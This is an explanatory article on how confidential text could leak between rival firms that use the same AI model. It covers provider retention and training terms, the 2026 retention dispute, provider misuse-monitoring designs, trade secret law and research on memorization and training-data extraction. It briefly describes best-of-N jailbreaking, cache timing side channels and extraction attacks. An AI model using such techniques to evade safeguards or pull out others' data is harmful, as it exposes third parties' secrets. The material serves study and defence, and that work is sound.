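# Leakage and convergence between firms that share one AI model

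## What do firms share when they use the same AI model?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains once, on broad data, and that many customers then use for many purposes. The familiar ones take a question or a document and return text, such as a summary, a computer program, a contract clause or a plan. Training one takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, so most firms rent access from a provider, the company that runs the model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats these models as a common, general-purpose input on which firms build applications. Competing firms often build on the same model.

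Sharing an AI model can lead to leakage and convergence. Leakage happens when information that one customer supplied reaches another, in its original wording or as an idea. Convergence happens when customers' outputs become more alike because they use the same or similar models, with no information passing between them.

Alder and Birch are two invented rival makers of commercial refrigerators. Alder's unpublished tests show that worn door seals cause most breakdowns in its refrigerators and that a cheap pressure sensor can detect the wear weeks ahead. Alder sends the test report to a model and asks for next year's product plan, and the model proposes a refrigerator that orders its own replacement seals. A month later Birch, which has never seen the report, sends the same model its catalogue and sales figures and asks for a product plan. The model again proposes a refrigerator that orders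 its own replacement seals.

Alder's information leaked if Birch would not have received this plan without Alder's report. If Birch would have received it anyway, the plans converged, perhaps because the model trained on many published articles about machines that predict their own repairs. Birch's plan reads the same in either case, so resemblance alone cannot show which happened. Leakage and convergence also need different remedies. A contract that forbids the provider from training on Alder's documents protects Alder against one form of leakage but does not prevent convergence.

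### How many firms are in this position

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary with the question. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in the last two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the figures released on October 22, 2026, which were 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 69% of firms were actively using AI.

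Payment records are more useful for identifying shared suppliers. Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, tracks which AI companies its business customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of them paid for AI in October 2026, with 44.8% paying Anthropic and 40.6% paying OpenAI. Because those two shares add up to 85.4%, at least 28.6% of the businesses, about half of those paying for AI, must have paid both companies. If two paying businesses are picked at random, the chance that both are Anthropic customers is about 62%. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses. Its index also misses free tools and AI features inside other software, as the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis noted in *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), and firms may well share a model through those without knowing it. Manufacturing ranks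 third among industries on Ramp's index, behind information and finance.

The measure has an even larger effect on how concentrated the market looks. Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 1,000 for a market of ten firms of equal size.

- In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the index for model services falls from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, when the four largest providers held 81% of the market.
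- Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) gives Anthropic 55% of what enterprises spend on direct access to models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Those three shares alone produce an index above 4,000.
- A count of the organizations that develop frontier models, the most capable ones, gives a very different picture: *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts that index at around 490 for 2025.

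These figures are compatible because many organizations make capable models and businesses spend most of their AI budget with two or three of them. Spending is the better guide to where rivals' documents end up. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that these heavy users are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. If spending tracks the amount of text that firms send, exposure is very uneven across firms.

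Firms that share a provider may still use different models, since each provider sells several. Firms also tend to use more than one provider. *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a May 2025 survey of 323 business leaders in which most respondents were using several models side by side.

### The path of one request

When Alder's engineer asks for a product plan, her software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for that request: her instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents. Willison (2024) explained in *Training is not the same as chatting* that a model is a stateless function, meaning that it takes in a text, computes what should come next and keeps nothing for the next call. A chatbot seems to remember the previous question only because the software sends that question again with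 the new one.

The software may also add material the engineer never typed. In retrieval, it searches a store of documents and puts the matches into the context before the model answers. If Alder connected its archive of service records, for example, the model would see the few records that matched the request.

The context goes to the provider's servers, which use the model's weights to produce an answer. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. The servers compute which token (a fragment averaging about three-quarters of a word) should come next, add it to the text, and repeat until the answer is complete. This does not change the weights. Willison quotes Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, who said that in 2024 the company ran its Claude models on tens of thousands of identical servers that all loaded the same file, and that "the model file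 never changes and is immutable once loaded."

The answer goes back to Alder, but the request can leave traces behind. Taking OpenAI as the example, customers who reach its models through the API, the channel by which other software calls a model, should expect the following by default:

- Logs for detecting abuse, which may contain prompts and answers, stay for up to 30 days unless the law or a safety need requires longer.
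- Files that the customer uploads stay until the customer deletes them.
- A prompt cache, the saved intermediate computation that lets a provider process a repeated beginning of a prompt faster, may stay in encrypted form on the machines that did the work for up to 24 hours.

Some customers can obtain zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises this to eligible API customers, except for images that its systems flag as possible child abuse material. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models in its own cloud, stores flagged prompts separately for each customer, and authorized employees can read them. A reviewer who opened Alder's report there would be an outsider reading a confidential document, but this would not yet be leakage in the sense above, because Birch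 would learn nothing from it.

So when Birch's request arrives, it runs through the same weights as Alder's, possibly on the same machine, and nothing from Alder's report has altered them. Alder and Birch share the weights, the hardware, the provider's software and the staff who run it, but not context. For Alder's text to reach Birch, either the provider must later train on it, or it must be in something that both customers' requests touch, such as a cache, a document store or a badly protected log. Early in the life of ChatGPT, David C and Paul J of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *ChatGPT and large language models* that a model does not automatically add what users type to what it offers other users, but that the provider can see and store this text and may build it into a later version.

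Since 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier chats in new ones. Willison conceded that his account of a chatbot that starts afresh each time no longer held for users with this memory feature. The feature adds notes from earlier chats, all about that user, to the context and does not change the model's weights.

Some memory systems, however, pool what they store. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes an experiment with one such system, in which agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps, handled simulated requests from bank customers. After each task an agent wrote a short rule into an external memory that later attempts could search. When agents received corrections after failed tasks, the success rate rose to 2.6 times that of an agent without the memory, with no change to the model's weights. Mistral Large and Claude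 Sonnet 5 then each read the notes that the other had built up. Mistral's success rate rose by 22 percentage points and Claude's by almost 7. The two models come from different companies and share no weights, so the lessons passed between them through the notes alone. This is useful inside one firm, but if a software supplier served both Alder and Birch from one such store, the rule about door seals could pass between them in the same way. The system in the experiment can divide its memory into isolated domains with separate access rights, but this would prevent the leak only if someone set the boundaries correctly.

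### Where customer text can enter training

Training is the process that does change the weights. It comes in stages, and customer data could enter at each of them.

In pretraining, the developer runs terabytes of text from web pages, books and scientific papers through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Customer text would enter at this stage if the provider added stored conversations to the pretraining data, or if a confidential document was already on the public web.

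Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often prompts paired with good answers. If the provider fine-tunes its general model on customers' conversations, all customers then use weights shaped partly by those conversations. If Alder pays for its own fine-tuned version, the examples affect only that version. Microsoft, for example, reserves such a version for the customer whose data trained it.

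In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Customers can supply the scores without knowing it, by accepting a suggestion or complaining about it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant, collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and turns the users' reactions into scores. After testing the adjusted weights, the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by about 3%. A score contains much less information than a document, but the update changes how likely the model is to repeat what it did in those sessions, which was work on customers' code.

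Retrieval differs from these three, though it is often listed with them, because it adds documents to the model's context without changing its weights. A firm can remove its archive from all future answers by disconnecting it, whereas text that a model has trained on is hard to remove.

Whether a provider may train on Alder's report depends first on the terms Alder accepted. Business terms usually rule out training unless the customer agrees to it, while consumer terms often allow it unless the user objects. The provider may therefore be allowed to train on the report if an engineer pastes it into a personal account. Even if the report is used in training, it is one text among a vast number, and the model may not memorize it, that is, store it closely enough to be made to reproduce it.

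Timing also limits what training can explain. Alder's report can influence Birch's answer through training only after the provider puts new weights into service, and many models stay unchanged for months. If both firms' requests ran on the same version of the model, training on Alder's report cannot have affected Birch's answer. Cursor's five-hour cycle makes the delay much shorter, and *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) shortens it further with a service that keeps training a model on its agents' experience while they work. Most providers currently run their models with fixed weights, but they could choose otherwise.

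### The possible routes

Banks had to consider leakage early because regulators can fine them for losing client data. *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, a checklist from the open-source finance foundation FINOS, tells firms to examine shared systems, stored logs, caching and memorization before they send anything to an outside model. The table below adds retrieval, memory and convergence, which involves no leak.

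| Route | What would have to happen for Birch's plan to resemble Alder's, or for Birch to learn something about Alder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The provider trains on Alder's text or on signals from its sessions, puts the new weights into service, and the model then gives Birch the text or the idea | Leakage |
| Caches | Alder's and Birch's requests use the same cache, and Birch can tell from a faster response that somebody has already sent a particular text | Leakage |
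| Retrieval and memory | Alder's document, or a note drawn from its sessions, sits in a store that Birch's requests also search, and no access check stops the match | Leakage |
| Software faults | A bug or a break-in delivers Alder's logs, files or answers to the wrong customer | Leakage |
| Similar answers | Alder and Birch ask similar questions of the same or similar weights | Convergence |

The cache route is a side channel, a way of learning hidden information from a by-product such as response time. Birch would learn from it only that a text had gone through the system, which is much less than a copy of the report but could still confirm a guess.

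Four of the five routes need a decision by the provider, a design that lets customers' data mix, or a mistake. The last needs none of these and can operate whenever two customers ask for similar things. This has happened on a large scale in academic research. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) reports that 95% of papers studying closed models, which outsiders can use only through a provider, use OpenAI's. Quirks of one company's product, such as its cultural slant or safety filters, therefore appear across thousands of studies as if they were properties of language models in general, and the studies make similar errors without any research group having to see another's data.

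When many firms rely on one AI model, a systematic bias or an outage affects all of them at once. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) adds that a single firm cannot see this shared dependence from its own position or remove it with its own controls. If the model underestimates the cost of a pressure sensor, for example, Alder and Birch may both launch a refrigerator at a price that loses money, each believing the miscalculation was its own.

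## What may a provider keep, read and train on?

Alder's report can reach Birch through training only if the provider kept a copy and had permission to train on it. A bug or a break-in can also expose text, but only if the provider still has it. A contract can be strict about training and loose about storage, or the reverse, so a firm has to check each separately.

### The published terms

OpenAI and Anthropic receive most of what businesses spend on direct access to models, and both set different terms for personal subscribers than for organizations. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on August 24, allows the company to train on what people type into personal ChatGPT accounts unless they opt out. The policy does not cover business products or the API. Since March 2023, OpenAI has trained on API data only when the customer has opted in.

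Anthropic makes the same promise to organizations. It wrote in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it has "never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will." Its personal plans work more like ChatGPT's. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user switched the setting off, and that it would keep conversations for up to five years if the user left the setting on.

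| Product | Trains on content by default | How long the provider keeps content | Who may read it | Metadata and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; longer for legal or security reasons | OpenAI and the contractors that support its services | Features used, times of use, ratings of answers |
| ChatGPT, business plans | No, unless the organization opts in | Qualifying organizations set the period | The organization's administrators can open employees' chats | Usage data |
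| OpenAI API | No, unless the customer opts in | Abuse logs for up to 30 days; files and some other items until the customer deletes them | OpenAI, to enforce its usage policies | Results of safety checks, usage statistics, templates for structured answers |
| Claude, personal plans (2025 terms) | Yes, unless the user switches the setting off | Up to five years with the setting on | Anthropic staff, to enforce its usage policy or handle feedback | Ratings of answers |
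| Claude, business plans and API | No, unless the customer gives permission | At least 30 days for the most capable models, with exceptions; as agreed for the others | Automated systems, then a few approved reviewers if a conversation is flagged | Results of safety checks; usage data in aggregate |

Google and Microsoft also treated business customers differently from free or consumer users in their 2025 terms. Google did not use the prompts of paying Gemini API customers to improve its products, but it did use free-tier prompts, which human reviewers could read. If a reviewer read a conversation from the consumer Gemini app, Google could keep it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. Microsoft trained on conversations with its consumer Copilot assistant in many countries unless the user opted out, but it did not train on prompts sent through Microsoft 365 Copilot or its Azure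 cloud.

Zero data retention (ZDR) applies only to some features of OpenAI's API, and OpenAI approves customers for it individually. If Alder loads its service records into one of OpenAI's vector stores, which are searchable archives used for retrieval, OpenAI keeps them until Alder deletes them, even if Alder has ZDR. The same is true of uploaded files, fine-tuning jobs and saved conversations. Even when ZDR covers a request, its prompt cache can remain after the model has answered. When the model calls another company's tool, that company's retention policy applies to whatever the model sends it.

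Anthropic limits ZDR to eligible parts of its API, products that run on a business customer's API key, and Claude Code, its programming assistant, on Enterprise plans. It retains conversations from the ordinary Claude chat window on Enterprise plans, so a firm with a ZDR agreement can still have employee chats stored on Anthropic's servers. As of June 2026, Anthropic also kept the results of its safety classifiers, which label requests as harmful or harmless, for ZDR customers.

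### How company text ends up under weaker terms

The simplest way is a personal account, even a paid one. ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscriptions carry consumer terms, and OpenAI does not offer ZDR on them. If Alder's engineer pastes the test report into her own Plus account, Alder has no contract with OpenAI covering that text.

Employers can detect some of this. OpenAI may tell an employer that someone has opened an account with a company email address, so that the employer can bring it into the business account. Employers get no such notice about an account under a private address. Some employees may therefore prefer a private address, because administrators can read what they write in a business account.

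Deleting the conversation later may not undo the mistake. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, except for material it has already stripped of names and other identifying details and separated from the account of a user who allowed training. OpenAI promises not to try to re-identify this material, but may use it for research and product improvement or share it with third parties.

That protects the engineer's privacy but does little for her employer, because Alder's finding about door seals contains no names to remove. *Customer data for AI use* (Brown, 2026) gives a very similar example, in which a manufacturer hands an AI vendor twenty years of equipment-failure records and the vendor strips out employee names, customer identifiers and serial numbers. The remaining data can still show that a certain combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history predicts a failure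 three weeks ahead, and a competitor could gain far more from that pattern than from the record of any single failure. Brown, a technology lawyer, calls the result a "knowledge leak", in which the vendor's shared system improves and rivals benefit without seeing a document.

Brown also mentions a proposed deal in which Google would buy Spirit Airlines' de-identified business data, including years of internal communications, for $10 million. Google has said the data could be useful for product development and AI training. The price gives some idea of what de-identified records are worth, though a typical customer's prompts would be worth far less than a whole company's archive.

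Metadata is harder to assess because providers describe it only in outline. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, published in September 2026, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic collect it from business customers. OpenAI uses it to understand how people use its services. Anthropic says that it aggregates and anonymizes usage data, and neither company trains models on it. OpenAI's rules on where it stores data treat a "structured output schema" as system data, which falls outside the protections for customer content. A schema is a template that tells the model which fields to fill in. If Alder's template has fields for seal wear, pressure drop and weeks to failure, the field names alone reveal much of its method. Brown similarly notes that the categories a company uses to organize its records can show how it thinks.

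OpenAI told ChatGPT users in 2025 that if they rated an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it could train on the whole conversation, even if they had opted out of training. An engineer who opted out and then clicked thumbs-up on a product plan would have allowed OpenAI to train on the test report she gave ChatGPT to write it.

Free API tiers are a particular risk for developers. If someone at Alder builds a quick prototype on Google's free tier and tests it with real service records, the terms allow Google to use those records. Even if the prototype later moves to a paid account, the old terms still apply to the records Google has already collected.

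Many firms never deal with the model's provider, because they buy software from a vendor that calls a model in the background. The provider's promise not to train then covers the vendor's account, and the vendor may reserve its own rights over the firm's data. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) explains that clauses allowing a vendor to "improve" or "enhance" its products, often written before generative AI existed, can extend to training a model that serves other customers. The article cites TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts, which found that 92% of AI contracts gave the vendor rights over customer data beyond what it needed to deliver the service, compared with 63% across the market.

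The 92% covers any right to use data beyond delivering the service, including a right to compile usage statistics, so it doesn't measure how many vendors train on customer data. But many of the contracts allowed vendors to use customer data for competitive intelligence, which is closer to what Alder should fear. If Alder and Birch buy maintenance software from a supplier that trains one prediction model on all its customers' repair histories, Alder's tests will improve Birch's predictions, and both contracts may permit this.

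### The retention dispute of 2026

Until June 2026, a large firm could usually keep a provider from storing its data by signing a zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement. On June 9, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for 30 days. Both are built on the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale with additional safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while Mythos goes only to approved partners. The research firm Forrester told clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that the rule overrode existing ZDR agreements.

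Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a safety reason for retaining data. Some attacks can't be detected from any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through, and each may look like an odd but harmless question. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also stretch over many sessions. A provider can find the pattern only if it keeps the earlier requests long enough to compare them with the later ones.

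Under the rule, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations by default. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log that they could not alter recorded each access. After 30 days Anthropic deleted the data unless it had been flagged or the law required keeping it. Customers could also keep sensitive work out of retention, because ZDR still applied to Anthropic's older models and a firm could turn retention on in one workspace, a separately managed part of its account, without affecting the others. For customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stayed inside that cloud.

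For Alder, the rule would have meant that a copy of its data was kept for 30 days and that a few people might read it. As long as Anthropic kept its word, the data would not have been used for training, but many customers reacted as if it would be. *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an anonymous consultant who described an "almost allergic reaction" among companies. In July, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Alex Karp of Palantir warned firms that relying on the leading AI companies could cost them their know-how. Both men run companies that sell alternatives, but some of the worry was better founded. Forlini also reports that data security experts think providers may have subtler ways than training to learn how customers operate. A few executives feared that providers would use what they learned to launch competing products.

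Regulated firms objected that rules on legal privilege, inside information and drug-safety reports restrict who may see certain documents, and that reviewers at Anthropic were not among those permitted. Storage at the provider is also hard to reconcile with European data protection law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success," especially if competitors did not follow.

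On August 19 OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system that would look for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. According to The Next Web, The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. OpenAI said that some providers' retention requirements conflicted with many organizations' security obligations. Both companies, however, hold that checking one request at a time is no longer enough to manage the risk.

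Anthropic responded on September 1 with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a design it had developed with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero retention.

Some companies remained distrustful after the announcement. Two weeks later, Tom's Hardware relayed a report by The Information that Nvidia, Palantir and other companies were limiting which models their employees could use and for which tasks. IBM had similarly restricted employees' use of Siri in 2012 because their questions went to Apple's servers. By October, Forlini found, more firms were considering open models, which they could download and run on their own equipment. No outside provider then handles their data, but running a model this way takes technical skill and may mean giving up the strongest models.

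### How the new safeguards work

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools could detect it. Each question looks ordinary on its own, but together they look like preparation for a break-in. A system that checks each request and then discards it cannot connect the questions.

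Under PSP with zero retention, the customer stores its prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's automated systems process related requests together. When they find a risk, OpenAI receives a signal giving the category and severity of the activity, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can act against the account based on the signal, and a customer that disagrees can share the conversation in an appeal. OpenAI also announced a second version, which stores the content on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

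EFS works similarly but leaves more of the judgment to the customer. A firm keeps its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own keys, and Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen passwords or attempts to develop weapons. A suspicious pattern triggers what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The customer's security team then opens the transcripts in its own storage and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment.

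Neither system is zero retention in the original sense. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* points out that customers under EFS must still store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. A log that was not kept before now exists, and a thief who breaks into Alder's cloud account could find it. This copy replaces one that Alder could not see, and Alder has to protect it itself.

When the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider's staff cannot browse the archive, but the provider's software can still read the text. The model has to process a prompt in readable form to answer it, and the monitoring software has to read stored text to look for patterns. The new designs remove the provider's long-term copy and its employees' ability to open conversations, both of which are possible sources of leakage through human error or theft.

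In EFS, storage in the customer's cloud, customer-held keys and fully automated review are each opt-in, so a firm that joins without switching on all three may have less protection than it thinks. Anthropic does not charge for them, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage and data transfer.

By early December 2026 both systems existed, with restrictions. Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23. It runs on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, and support is planned for Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for AI models. The 30-day rule remains the default for the models listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which has included Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 since November 9. While they wait for EFS, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications, but Anthropic describes this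 as temporary and reserves the right to withdraw it.

OpenAI's developer documentation now treats PSP as a regular option for approved customers who set up their own storage, and consumer plans remain outside it. The documentation also contains two exceptions that narrow the promise of August:

- Under "Private Retention," OpenAI may decide that a particular customer cannot use a particular model with ZDR. It then keeps that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reviews it unless the law requires it.
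- Under "Safety Retention," OpenAI may do the same where it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. In that case it can keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff can read it.

OpenAI must notify the customer in writing beforehand in both cases. The difference between the two companies is therefore smaller than it appeared in the public argument. Anthropic keeps data from its strongest models unless a customer qualifies for an exception, while OpenAI lets approved customers avoid retention unless OpenAI invokes an exception. Both companies keep a 30-day log for customers with an ordinary account and no ZDR agreement.

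### What a customer can check and enforce

A customer can verify some of these promises but has to take the most important one on trust. A firm that stores its files in its own cloud account can see in its access logs when the monitoring software read them, and it can cut off that access by withdrawing the key. OpenAI also offers customer-held keys to ChatGPT Enterprise customers who have a named account representative. But no customer can inspect a training dataset. If Alder suspects that its report went into one, its own logs will show that the report left its systems, but not what happened to it afterwards.

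Outside audits give customers some assurance. OpenAI tells businesses that independent auditors validate its testing and monitoring of data protection. Such audits usually examine whether a company has suitable controls, such as limits on who can open a database, and whether those controls worked during a set period. A finding that access controls worked doesn't mean the auditor traced every document that went into a model. A firm with enough bargaining power could ask for an audit of the training data itself, including a list of the sources the provider allowed.

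Brown observes that contracts usually settle who owns the data and when the vendor must delete it. But deleting the files does not remove what a shared model has already learned from them. He would have the parties negotiate what a system may learn from the data and whether that learning must stay with the customer. Alder could negotiate such terms with its software suppliers, for instance by allowing a vendor to train a model for Alder alone. It has less room to negotiate with a large provider, whose standard terms few customers can change.

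If a provider broke its promise, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could act. In January 2024 it warned companies that sell access to AI models that they could be liable for breaking privacy commitments to their customers. A month later, PYMNTS notes, the agency added that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it collects data under one set of commitments and then quietly changes its terms to allow AI training. The FTC can also require a company to delete its models. In 2021 it required this of Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, which had misled users about its facial recognition feature and trained the models on their photos.

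Brown's deletion clause lacks this remedy, but Everalbum's models were small and belonged to one app. Ordering a provider to destroy a foundation model that many thousands of firms depend on would be far more drastic, and the FTC would probably look for a lesser remedy. Alder could not bring such a case itself, since only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act. It would have to complain to the FTC or sue for breach of contract, and in a lawsuit it would need evidence that the provider had trained on its report.

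Courts can also override a promise to delete. In May 2025, in the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have erased, including conversations that users had deleted. The order covered personal accounts and API customers without ZDR, but not Enterprise customers. Customers with ZDR had no logs to preserve. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended that September, but in November the judge ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. If someone had pasted a test report into one of those conversations, de-identification would hide who wrote it, but the plaintiffs' lawyers could still read its findings.

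Trade secret law gives Alder a claim of its own, but only if Alder has protected its secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies only if the owner has taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret" and the information has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. An owner can share a secret without losing protection, as firms often do with contractors who are bound to keep it confidential. But the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right in it.

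By that standard, Alder's position is fairly strong if the engineer sent the report through a business account whose terms bind the provider to confidentiality and rule out training. It is much weaker if she pasted the report into a personal account whose terms allow training, particularly if Alder knew that employees were doing this and did nothing. To decide whether Alder's precautions were reasonable, a court would probably look at whether it had a written policy, supplied approved accounts, and kept its most valuable documents away from services that store them. Retention also matters, but less than training, because a provider that stores a document under a duty of confidence is like any other contractor that keeps a client's files.

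The second half of the definition creates a problem that better contracts cannot solve. If Birch can get the idea of a self-ordering door seal by asking a public model an ordinary question, Birch's lawyers can argue that the idea was readily available by proper means and was never a secret. The Act also does not count independent derivation as "improper means", so Alder has no claim against Birch if the two plans merely converged. Even if the idea leaked through the weights, Birch would generally be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the idea had been improperly obtained, and it could not learn that from the model's answer. Alder would do better to pursue the provider, but it would have to show that the idea came from its own report and not from the articles about machine maintenance on which the model had also trained.

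## Can a model repeat one customer's text to another?

Suppose Alder's engineer pasted the test report into a personal account, the provider trained on it, and the newly trained model now answers Birch. Birch sees Alder's words only if the model memorized them and Birch's prompt causes the model to repeat them. Researchers have studied both steps since 2018.

### Memorization, extraction and exposure

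Training raises the probability that a model gives to each token of the training text. Most documents have only a slight, general effect. A document about refrigerators, for example, makes the model a little better at writing about refrigerators. Sometimes, though, the model memorizes a particular string, meaning that it gives that string a far higher probability than comparable strings. A memorized string is extracted only when someone prompts the model and it outputs the string.

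Much later work uses the definition in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string is extractable with k tokens of context if it follows a passage of k tokens in the training data and the model, given that passage and always choosing the likeliest next token, produces the string exactly. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", the model might supply the number when given the first four words. Researchers usually give the model 50 tokens and check the next 50. This test is strict because the probabilities multiply, so a model with a 90% chance of getting each token right has only about a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right.

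A model can also store a secret too weakly for it to come out. To detect this, researchers use a canary, a unique made-up string that they place in the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, hid random numbers this way, trained a model, and ranked every number they could have hidden by the probability the model gave it. They called the result exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

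A six-digit code has a million possible values, and log₂ of a million is about 19.9. If the true code ranks first, log₂ of its rank is zero and the exposure is 19.9 bits, the maximum. If it ranks thousandth, the exposure is about 10 bits, and someone who guesses in the model's order needs 1,000 guesses instead of about half a million. A code the model never saw will typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1 bit.

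A model can have high exposure for a secret without revealing it to an ordinary user. In one of the 2018 tests, the hidden number ranked first among a billion and began with a 2, but the most likely digit after the opening words was 0. A casual user would therefore have got a different number, though a patient attacker could have found the right one. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) tests fine-tuned models both for exposure and for generated answers that contain the code, because exposure can rise slightly even when no answer contains it.

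### Rare outputs

Even if a model is unlikely to produce a string in any one query, it can be likely to do so over many. If each query produces the string with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, that chance is about 63% after a million queries and 95% after three million. After a billion queries, the string will have appeared about a thousand times.

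That is the chance that somebody receives the string. If Birch sends 10,000 of the queries, its own chance is about 1%. The formula assumes that all queries are equally likely to bring the string out, which is unrealistic. A request for a soup recipe is unlikely to produce a report on door seals, so Birch, which asks about refrigerators, is more likely to receive Alder's text than a random customer is. However, most people who received a stray part number would not recognize it.

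A model can memorize text that it is very unlikely to output, even over a huge number of queries. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes passages of books to which a model gave probabilities around 10⁻²¹. These passages count as memorized because the model gave even lower probabilities to comparable passages it had never seen. At a thousand queries a second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of generating one of them. The paper therefore proposes calling a text extractable only if it is memorized and a realistic number of queries can produce it. With a budget of 100,000 queries, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, although the model had memorized 68.5% of the book.

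### From canaries to ChatGPT

The 2018 experiments mostly used tiny models. One had 600,000 parameters (weights) and trained on five megabytes of financial news, to which the researchers had added a sentence containing a social security number. The model completed the number when given its first few digits. The researchers also trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees, which a US regulator had released, and recovered three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they tested. In training sets that small, a single secret makes up a noticeable share of the text.

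Their study of Google's Smart Compose is much closer to Alder's situation. Smart Compose suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Google trained it on the private mail of millions of people, and it offers its suggestions to other people. The researchers inserted canaries between one and 10,000 times into a training run of a billion sequences. Canaries that appeared once left no measurable trace. At 10,000 appearances the exposure reached 10, which means the model gave the canary about a thousand times the probability of another random phrase. That was still far too low for extraction.

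In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues then examined GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of public web text. They generated 600,000 samples, inspected the 1,800 most suspicious ones, and confirmed with OpenAI that 604 contained training text word for word. These included news stories, error logs, source code and the contact details of private individuals. Some items appeared on only one web page, such as the usernames of six people in a chat-room conversation.

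However, a single page can repeat the same text, and one page in GPT-2's training data listed some web addresses many times. The largest version of GPT-2 produced every tested address that occurred 33 times or more and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. Training went through the data about twelve times, so the model processed an address with 33 occurrences roughly 400 times.

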